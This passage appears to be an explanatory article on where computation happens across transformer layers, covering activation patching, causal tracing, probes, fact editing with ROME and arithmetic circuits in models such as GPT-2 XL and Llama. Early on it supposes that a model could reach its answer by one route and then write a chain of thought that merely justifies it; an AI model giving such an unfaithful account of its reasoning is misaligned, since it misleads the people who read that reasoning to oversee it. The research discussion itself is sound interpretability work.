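# Where Reasoning Happens Across a Transformer's Layers, and What It Means for Reading a Model's Answers

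## How the influence of a layer is measured

The language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next word of a text by passing it through a stack of processing steps called layers. Small research models have two layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, has 80. Researchers can pause the computation at any layer, change the numbers there and let it continue. They often find that a given piece of content, such as a recalled fact or a number from the question, affects the answer only in some layers.

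This affects how far people can trust what a model writes about itself. Many models now write out their reasoning before the answer, in a chain of thought, and people read it to see how the model got there. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition, under which the reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects the process inside the model that led to the decision. But the model could reach its answer some other way and then produce the text to justify it. If a written step affects the answer only within a narrow band of layers, or hardly at all, that might count against the explanation, or it might just be how transformers work.

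### One prompt through the stack

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for beginners in this kind of research. Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), and the model keeps one such vector at every token position. That vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, can write the state after any layer as a running sum:

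state after layer L = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to L have added

Two kinds of component add to the vector at each position. Attention moves information only forwards in the text, so the position of "of" can take in what the model has stored at "Colosseum", but not the reverse. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. In the Colosseum prompt, a plausible route is that MLPs add facts about the landmark at the last token of its name, and attention in some later layer copies the city to the position of "of". After the final layer, the unembedding step converts the vector at that position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Here "Rome" gets the highest logit. To write more than one token, the model appends each new token to the prompt and runs all its layers again.

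### Reading a layer versus depending on it

A researcher might ask whether "Rome" can be read from the vector at layer 20, or whether the model's answer depends on that vector. A lot of confusion about where a model does something comes from mistaking one question for the other.

Probes and the logit lens test whether information can be read from a layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer's vectors to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. A high score needs checking, because a probe can succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which words get random labels.

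The logit lens applies the unembedding at a middle layer to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there, and it needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The first layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right type, then better guesses, often close to the final one well before the last layer. In a text that repeats the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers, even though the model must have kept it in some form all along in order to copy it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on other models, such as BLOOM and GPT Neo, the lens fails to give plausible predictions at all.

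A layer can contain information that the lens doesn't show, and some of the information that can be read from it may have no effect on the model's output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover the nesting depth, yet removing the direction the probe found did not change accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its matching opener, cut accuracy on widely separated brackets by 0.967 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link.

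The split between readable and used information is not quite clean, because whether information counts as "unused" can depend on where one removes it. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe directions from the vectors that attention uses to match one position with another, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89.

Larger models also show a gap between what a probe can read and what affects the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a probe to distinguish true from false statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (48% of depth) and split the model's state there into many small features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 of them flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. In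 image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer positions that influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count at those positions, but altering them had no effect.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Testing whether an answer depends on a state requires changing the state. The crudest method is ablation, which means removing a component or part of a state, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and seeing what the model loses. But one vector holds many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a sentence about the Colosseum. The model's state reflects that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location.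 Ablation does damage if any of these matters, so the damage doesn't show which one did.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. It replaces a state with the state from another run of the same model, so it tests only the difference between the two prompts. Patching in a state from "The Louvre is in" tests the effect of the landmark, while patching in one from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests the effect of the language. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

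Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda set out the procedure as three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). With the Colosseum as the clean prompt and the Eiffel Tower as the corrupted one, it goes like this:

1. Clean run. The model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. Corrupted run. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher records the output.
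3. Patched run. The model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but at one layer and one position the researcher overwrites its state with the saved one from the clean run.

(The corrupted run can also come from adding random noise to the clean prompt, and that choice can change the result.)

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. To make results comparable across prompts, researchers rescale them, with the formula that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies at every layer and token position:

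normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With these numbers, the score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch closed half of the gap. A score of 1 means the patch fully recovered the clean result, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative score means it pushed the output further from the clean answer.

In this example, the answer has already flipped at a score of 0.5. The logit difference is then 1, which makes "Rome" about 2.7 times as likely as "Paris", whereas in the corrupted run "Paris" was about 7 times as likely as "Rome". The answer switches when the difference passes zero, at a score of 0.33. A measure that only counted correct answers would show no effect below that score and complete success above it, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploratory work. They also point out that a patch can bring the difference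 to zero merely by damaging the model, so that the two cities become equally likely. Here, such a patch would score 0.33 despite carrying no information about Rome. Checking the two logits separately addresses this problem.

### From single patches to a layer profile

Repeating the patch at each layer in turn gives a layer profile. The figures below are invented and assume a model with 32 layers. For simplicity, each landmark is a single token, and the patch is always applied at that token's position.

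| Layer | Depth | Patched logit difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 31% | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 63% | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| 28 | 88% | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The 1.0 at layer 4 is weak evidence of that layer's influence. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching the landmark's position at the very bottom of the stack is equivalent to swapping in the other prompt, which guarantees full recovery. A patched state also includes everything that earlier layers have added to it, so a high score at layer 10 doesn't show that layer 10 contributed anything. The informative part of such a profile is where the score changes from one layer to the next.

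Real profiles do not always have a clear peak. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched single layers from runs with a correct answer into runs with an incorrect one and found no layer or band that stood out. The computation may be spread over many layers, or single-layer patches may be too weak to locate it. One of the models, StableLM-2, showed uniform recovery above 1 at every layer, which the paper attributes to an indexing mismatch that made the patch insert nearly finished states at every layer.

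The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can find different components. If the model needs two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the answer, so only the necessity test finds both. The sufficiency test is the one that finds both when either component is enough, because the model can then lose one without any change in its answer. Some models also contain backup components that take over when another fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked less than a third as important as it was.

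### Handover

The upper layers may still use the landmark even though the scores in the table fall to zero.

In another hypothetical 32-layer model, the prompt is "Sam has 7 apples and buys 2 more. Sam now has". At layer 15 (47% of depth), attention copies the 7 to the last token's position, and later layers do the addition there. A researcher replaces the state at the 7's position with the state from a prompt that has a 4 instead. Patching at any layer up to 15 changes the answer from 9 to 6. Patching after layer 15 has no effect, because the last position already has the 7. The profile for the 7's position is therefore zero from there on, although the answer still depends on that number. At the last position, patching has no effect in the early layers and a strong effect later. The depth at which the effect passes from one position to the other is called the handover.

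Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, measured handovers in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, using 4,096 pairs of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The number reaches the last position at layer 15 (47% of the way through the model). Patching that position with the state from "two days after Monday" made the model answer "five days after Thursday" with Saturday, which is two days after Thursday. Patches of this kind worked 81% of the time. The weekday's handover comes slightly later. Patching the weekday at its own position stops working after about layer 17 (53%), and the finished answer appears at the last position around layer 18 (56%).

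An early layer can also show zero effect because later layers can get the same information from other positions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word, and patched a single position with its state from a run without the instruction. In the first 18 of 28 layers, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, since the instruction was still available at other positions. At the last layer, in cases where the model had obeyed, the same patch raised the probability by 0.38.

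A layer profile therefore depends on the token position as well as the model. A zero means that changing this position at this depth no longer affects the answer, or doesn't affect it yet. The model may still have used the position's content at another depth.

The same holds for written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues studied three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in text before answering. In one example, they asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, paired this with the same question about a hexagon, and patched the token in the reasoning that stated the result. The normalised effect reached about 0.5 and faded in later layers. Patches at the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect at about the depth where the first effect faded, so influence passed from the chain of thought to the answer in the middle of the stack.

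If patching a token that states the conclusion changes the answer, that is good evidence that the answer drew on the written text. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it doesn't show whether the earlier steps produced that conclusion. Some researchers also argue that altering the reasoning and observing the answer mostly tests a model's consistency with itself. Both problems apply to scores that combine many patches into one number, such as the CoT Mediation Index, which compares the damage from patching reasoning tokens with the damage from patching other tokens.

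## Recalling a single fact: a middle-layer peak that depends on the method

The best-known layer profile comes from a study of factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, with text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and looked for the internal states that lead it to answer "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption.

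The team added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, here the Space Needle, before the first layer. The noise had three times the normal spread of token vectors. Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, it cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%. The team then restored one clean state at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

Restoring a state had a strong effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer from that vector. The other was the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the state at layer 15 (31% of depth) recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points, a little under half of the probability that had been lost.

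To see which component was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs alone. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent ones together. The best such block, centred on layer 17 (35%), recovered 6.6 points, while attention at the same token recovered only 1.6. When they held the MLPs at their noised values, restoring the subject's state in the lowest layers no longer helped, though restoring it in higher layers still did. Recall therefore seems to require some processing of the subject's state by the middle MLPs.

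"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the middle MLPs look up facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact. The paper tests this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model, for example, places the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard editing test, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, which looked like strong support for the proposed location.

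Meng and colleagues reported exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". They got similar profiles with several other kinds of noise, but did not try replacing the noise with another subject's name.

### Another name instead of noise

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda made that comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. They patched MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. They found a clear peak around layer 16 (33%) with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with a swapped name, whichever metric they used. Across several block widths (the number of layers patched at once), the peak was two to five times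 as high with noise as with a swapped name.

Part of the gap may come from what each corruption removes. Noise on "Eiffel Tower" hides both which landmark it is and that it is a landmark. Swapping in "Colosseum" changes only which landmark it is, so this method misses components that respond equally to any landmark. If the middle MLPs do much of this general processing, they should score high under noise and low under swapping. Both profiles could then be right, because the two methods measure different things.

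Noise may also disrupt the model's normal processing. Fred Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) copy the name they attend to. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When noise was added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the full logit difference when the corruption was a swapped name (a normalised score of 1.04), but only about half of it when the corruption was noise (0.49). So the noise did damage beyond removing the name, at least on this task.

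The noise level is a further problem. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can answer correctly despite the corruption, which leaves little to restore.

Noise-based results still have some value. Noise does not always exaggerate a peak, and one can't tell in advance how its results will compare with those of another method. When Fred Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs during addition and subtraction in GPT-J, another open model, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies triggers that switch a model's output language. Noise produced garbled text in 6 of 10 test cases there, but the paper's structural conclusions held when the test was rerun with neutral words instead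 of noise.

The choice of metric affects the token position as well. For each combination of corruption and metric, Fred Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped name | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, and with that combination the subject's last token clearly has the largest effect. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect. The evidence that recall happens at the subject's last token is therefore weaker than the original heatmaps suggest.

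### How wider blocks make taller peaks

Patching ten layers together can also inflate a peak. Fred Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a block of layers together with the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, the block's peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

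When effects are measured in probability, patching several layers together can produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, even if the layers don't interact. In an invented example, there are two possible answers, and the right one trails by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. Patching any one of five layers adds 1 logit. This raises the probability to 4.7%, a gain of 2.9 points, so the five separate gains add up to about 15 points. Patching all five together puts the right answer 1 logit ahead, at 73%, a gain of 71 points.

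But the excess usually appeared with logit difference too, so there must be other causes. If only layer 15's MLP output is restored, the MLP at layer 16 still works from a mostly corrupted state and adds corrupted information of its own. Patching a block of layers together prevents this within the block. The layers may also produce part of the effect jointly, in which case the block's effect is real but can't be attributed to any single layer.

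Using blocks of layers widens a band as well as raising it. If only one layer matters, every ten-layer block that contains it will show an effect, so the profile will show a band ten layers wide, or 21% of the layers in GPT-2 XL. More generally, if a block shows an effect whenever it includes an important layer, *n* adjacent important layers appear as a band of *n* + *k* − 1 layers, where *k* is the width of the block.

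### Tracing a fact and editing it

ROME's success seemed to confirm the location independently of the tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results predict editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, using blocks of five MLPs, then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits at a given layer should work best for the facts traced to that layer.

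A stronger tracing effect at a layer did not predict more successful edits there. At layer 6 (21% depth), the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods normally change, but edits within the normal range still succeeded.

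The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. But tracing had little variation left to explain, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

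They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since all layers add to the same residual stream, a strong edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more specific mechanism, in which a ROME-style edit activates a dormant pathway through an MLP, whether or not the fact is stored there.

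This refutes using tracing to choose the layer at which to edit a particular fact. It also removes much of ROME's support for the original location, because an edit can succeed in the wrong place. It does not refute the tracing itself. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows which states carry the information, and they note that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

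Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthful answering in a 7-billion-parameter model. They picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best separated true from false answers. Simple edits worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which seemed to confirm the location. But once they optimised the edits, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. They also tried optimised edits on 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the effect of retraining the whole model, and none of those five was good at separating true from false answers.

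For practical editing, the exact location of a fact may not matter much. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On the dataset that Meng and colleagues introduced, the single layer in GPT-2 XL scored 0.987 out of 1, against 1.000 for the best layer per fact. The gap was wider on biographies, at 0.826 against 0.890. There, the layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 0.689, though this was still better than picking layers at random. Averages from tracing seem to be somewhat useful for choosing where to edit, even though the results for single facts are not.

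### Repeats on newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the noise method on 17 models. GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar pattern of large effects from early MLPs at the subject's last token. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention also stood out. But in a small Qwen model, blocking the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the effect of restoring the subject's state by only 8%, compared with 84% for blocking the corresponding MLP. Setting the outputs of five adjacent attention layers to zero did make a large difference. Choe and colleagues trust this last test most because, they argue, information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. They may be right, but zeroing removes everything those layers do, so the role of attention in Qwen remains uncertain.

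Other methods give some support for the same general region. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, it found a site in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token, mostly in the MLPs. Removing MLPs pointed to the same region, and so did a method based on gradients, which estimate how small changes in a state would affect the output.

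The exact layer is much less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for the wording "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. The layer also depends on the kind of knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in GPT-J, formulas and descriptions of rules peaked in layers 2–4 (7–14% depth), while instances of the same rules peaked in layers 13–15 (46–54% depth). When *Relation Also Knows* (2024) traced the words for the relation, such as "is located in", instead of the subject, the decisive position moved to the last of those words.

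In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give the most detailed alternative to a single storage site. They used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first copied the subject's state at some layer into all higher layers and checked whether the answer stayed correct. On average, further processing at the subject's position was unnecessary from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama (14%) and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen (22%).

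Hochman and colleagues next searched for a minimal set of layers that was enough to recall each fact, giving the skipped layers states from a prompt about another subject. Most facts needed several layers, and in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen, the set skipped at least one layer between its first and last. When they continued the search into higher layers, they found a second sufficient set for about 80% of the facts. These alternative sets ended around the middle of the model, at 44% of depth in Llama and 50% in Qwen. Without the other subject's states in the skipped layers, they ended at 55% and 58%, so the depth depended on the method here too.

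If recall is spread out and redundant in this way, that would explain why patching one MLP does so little and why edits work in so many places. It is unclear whether models use the alternative sets in normal operation or only when someone interferes with the usual one.

The evidence so far suggests that a broad range of early and middle layers adds information to the subject's state, with MLPs playing a large role in most of the models tested. There is much weaker evidence for a sharp peak or a single layer that stores a fact. Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it for six models, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B based on a tracing profile.

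### Checks for any claimed window

A claim that some content matters only in certain layers needs testing with at least two corruption methods. If the effect in those layers appears with noise but not with a swapped name or number, it may reflect damage to the model or general information that both prompts share. The claim also needs a second metric, preferably logit difference alongside probability, since the table above shows that changing only the metric can move the main effect to other tokens.

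The third check is to vary the width of the patched block, starting from a single layer. With ten-layer blocks, five important layers could produce a band 14 layers wide, which five-layer blocks should then narrow to nine. If single-layer patches show only a weak peak or none, as with the MLPs in GPT-2 XL, a strong peak from wider blocks is evidence only for the joint effect of the layers in the block.

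## Mental arithmetic: a few layers that move the numbers

Arithmetic gives better evidence of a narrow window of layers than factual recall does, at least in some models. To answer 42 + 17 − 8, a model has to bring together numbers from three different token positions. Two Llama models can do this in two of their 32 layers, although the calculation itself takes many more.

### Moving the numbers, then calculating

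Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave an early causal account in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave the 28-layer GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", saved the output of one attention layer or MLP at one position, and patched it into a run with different numbers. Their effect score is the average of the relative rise in the probability of the saved question's result and the relative fall in the probability of the other question's result, where the fall is divided by the probability after the patch. If the first probability rises from 2% to 4% and the second falls from 60% to 40%, the score is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

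At the last token, attention had a strong effect in layers 11–18 (39–64% of depth), and MLPs had one around layer 20 (71%). To find out what each contributes, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the patches with pairs of questions that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Attention still had its effect in the same layers, but the share of the total MLP effect (on a log scale) from last-token MLPs in the upper half of the stack fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the last token and MLPs there compute the result.

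Three other models showed a similar drop. The same MLPs mattered much less when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%). The patches used swapped numbers, so the finding doesn't depend on noise. It doesn't depend on a single metric either, since log probabilities led to the same conclusions. The experiments don't show how many of those eight attention layers the model needs.

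### Three constraints on one sum

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, approached this by taking away as much of the model's normal processing as they could while keeping its answers correct. They studied sums that a model answers directly, with no written steps. In Llama-3-8B, they ended up with three constraints, shown here on "42 + 17 − 8 =" (layers are numbered from 0):

1. In layers 0–14, no position may take in numbers from other positions.
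2. In layers 15 and 16 (47–50% of depth), the last token may read from every position. The other positions may not read from each other.
3. In layers 17–31, the last token has to finish the calculation alone.

The first constraint uses Context-Aware Mean Ablation (CAMA), which replaces each position's state after layer 14 with an average. For the position of 17, the researchers keep the 17 and put random numbers in front of it:

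replacement state at "17" = average state at "17" over prompts such as "63 + 17" and "5 + 17"

The average still reflects that this is a 17 and the second number in a sum, but it contains nothing about the 42. For the 8, they randomise both earlier numbers. The 42 has no number before it, so its state doesn't change. For the last token, they randomise all three numbers, so its state reflects the kind of sum but not the particular numbers.

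The operators stay fixed throughout, so the last token can already have "plus, then minus" before layer 15. CAMA shows only that the last token doesn't need the numbers until then.

The other two constraints use Attention-Based Peeking (ABP). Attention normally computes a score for each position it could read from and converts the scores into weights. ABP sets the score of a forbidden position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. In layers 15 and 16, ABP lets the last token read the 42, the 17 and the 8, but prevents the position of the 8 from reading the 17. From layer 17 on, the last token can read only its own state and the marker at the start of the text. Every position keeps access to that marker because the model breaks down without it.

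Mamidanna and colleagues found these boundaries by trying different values on sums of the form A + B + C. Accuracy stayed high with up to 15 waiting layers and collapsed with 16. With 15 waiting layers, the last token needed access to the other positions for at least two layers.

The early layers apparently have to process each number and the form of the sum, even if they don't combine any numbers. The researchers tried four other ways to keep the numbers from mixing, such as copying each token's starting vector straight to layer 15 or letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker, and all four reduced the score to zero. A researcher who had tried only these cruder methods might have concluded that the numbers must start mixing much earlier.

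### How much accuracy survives

The table gives the full model's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that the reduced model also gets right. The paper calls this share "faithfulness", but the term doesn't refer to written reasoning here. Both Llama models use the same boundaries.

| Sum | Llama-3-8B, full | Share kept | Llama-3.1-8B, full | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
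| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The reduced Llama-3-8B does badly on A − B + C, but so does the full model, which may have no consistent method for these problems. The reduced model loses a larger share of correct answers on multiplication than on most other types of problem. Oddly, it keeps a smaller share on A + B than on A + B + C, and the prompt format seems to be the reason. When the prompt was "The sum of A and B is", it kept 100% of the correct answers.

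It failed almost completely on word problems and code. For "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", it kept 0.5% of the correct answers, and for a short Python program that adds two numbers it kept 0.1%. The full model gets more than 99% of both right. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that such prompts need extra components for understanding language or code. Perhaps the numbers also reach the last token through other words, such as "cookies", and the constraints block that route. Either way, the two-layer transfer doesn't hold for addition in general, even within one model.

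It also doesn't hold in every model. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the best versions had nine waiting layers, followed by seven transfer layers in Pythia and eight in GPT-J. They kept between 44% and 79% of the correct answers, and no sharp boundary separated the settings that worked from those that didn't. GPT-J's transfer layers, 9–16 (32–57% of depth), largely overlap with the attention layers that Stolfo and colleagues found by patching.

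In the Llama models, the transfer between tokens takes up only 6% of the layers. That leaves 15 more layers (47% of the stack) for computation at the last token, and the calculation seems to need many of them. The logit lens ranks the right answer among its top three guesses only from around layer 24 (75%). Patching the position of the 17 in the reduced model would have no effect after layer 16, because the information would already have moved to the last token, even though the calculation would not yet have happened.

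### Whether the full model takes the same route

The reduced model shows that this route is enough for most of these sums, but the full model might do more. For instance, it could add 42 and 17 at the position of the 17 in the early layers, store the 59 there and use it later. When CAMA erases the 59, the model could still get the correct answer from the separate numbers. Transformers often have backups of this kind, as the experiments on factual recall showed.

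Mamidanna and colleagues call their circuit "sufficient and necessary", and some tests on the full Llama-3-8B support the claim that the transfer layers are necessary. They stopped the last token from reading any other position except the start marker, one layer at a time. Doing this at layer 15 caused a large drop on every type of sum, and at layer 16 it hurt all but two. They also removed attention heads from these two layers, starting with the least important. The full model still got 98.8% on A + B + C with only five of the 64 heads left, but it got 0.8% without those five. In the reduced model, three of the five attend to the first, second and third number respectively, and the full model's attention patterns look very similar.

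But layer 13 also matters to the full model on A − B + C and A − B − C. The reduced model blocks any transfer of numbers in that layer, yet keeps 99.5% of the correct answers on A − B − C. So the full model uses layer 13 but could apparently do without it. The evidence for necessity covers layer 15 and mostly layer 16. It doesn't rule out other routes in the full model.

A more direct test for a stored subtotal would be to plant a wrong one. The researcher would replace the state at the 17 with its state from "30 + 17", where any subtotal would be 47, and leave the 42 in place so that the last token can still attend to it. If the answer moved from 51 towards 39, that would be evidence that the model uses the subtotal. An average contains no particular subtotal, so it can't shift the answer towards a specific wrong value.

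Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied an unreduced model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2). Using a gradient-based estimate of patching effects, they found that MLPs at the positions of the numbers affected the answer only in the first 30 of 48 layers (up to 63% of depth). At the last token, the helpful MLPs were in layers 31–37 (65–77%). This agrees with the general picture that the calculation happens late, at the last token.

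Li and colleagues also found influential attention heads, all before layer 28 (58%), that move information between positions other than the last. The Llama experiment suggests that these transfers are unnecessary, but in Qwen they have a measurable effect. The two results may be compatible, since Qwen splits numbers into single digits that it has to recombine, and it also has to process brackets.

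The calculation at the last token can have several steps. Li and colleagues inserted states from that position into an expression made of zeros and checked which number the model produced. For some types of expression, the intermediate result (here the 4 from 6 − 2) became readable from around layer 31, then faded as the final result replaced it. The models may therefore work through the expression step by step across layers, even though they don't seem to do so across tokens.

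### A model that does store intermediate results

A transformer can learn to calculate step by step as it reads the tokens, if its training rewards that. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", where it had to give the value of c without writing out any steps. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so each result fit in one token. When the equations were always in the order of calculation, the model got 100% on chains of up to five steps, the longest in training, and nearly 90% on chains of seven.

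Patching the state at a single layer and token had little effect in this model, so Lin and colleagues patched 2×2 blocks of two adjacent layers and two adjacent tokens. The effect then ran diagonally, from the end of each equation to the end of the next in deeper layers. In a control like Stolfo and colleagues', they changed the early numbers but kept the value of d the same. The effect faded once d had been calculated, which suggests that the model passes on the value of d rather than the original numbers.

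The weak single-layer effects could mean that the model spreads each result over several states. Other block sizes gave a similar diagonal, so the overall pattern seems reliable. The exact layer of each step is less certain because each block covers two of the model's 12 layers.

With shuffled equations, the model learned a shortcut instead. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", it can compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 without working out a or b. This shortcut fails when a variable is subtracted, as in "b=3−a". On five-step problems in forward order, accuracy was 92% with no such equation, 20% with one and 3% with four. Patching experiments on a larger, pretrained GPT-2 fit this explanation and suggest that one model can solve different problems in different ways. Patching usually had an effect only at the number tokens and the output, but when a variable was subtracted, its position mattered too.

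GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the same weakness when it had to answer without written steps. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two variables were subtracted. It did better than that on nine-step problems without such subtractions, so problem length alone doesn't explain the drop. These results are only behavioural, so they don't show which layers or positions GPT-4o used.

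### Results before and during written steps

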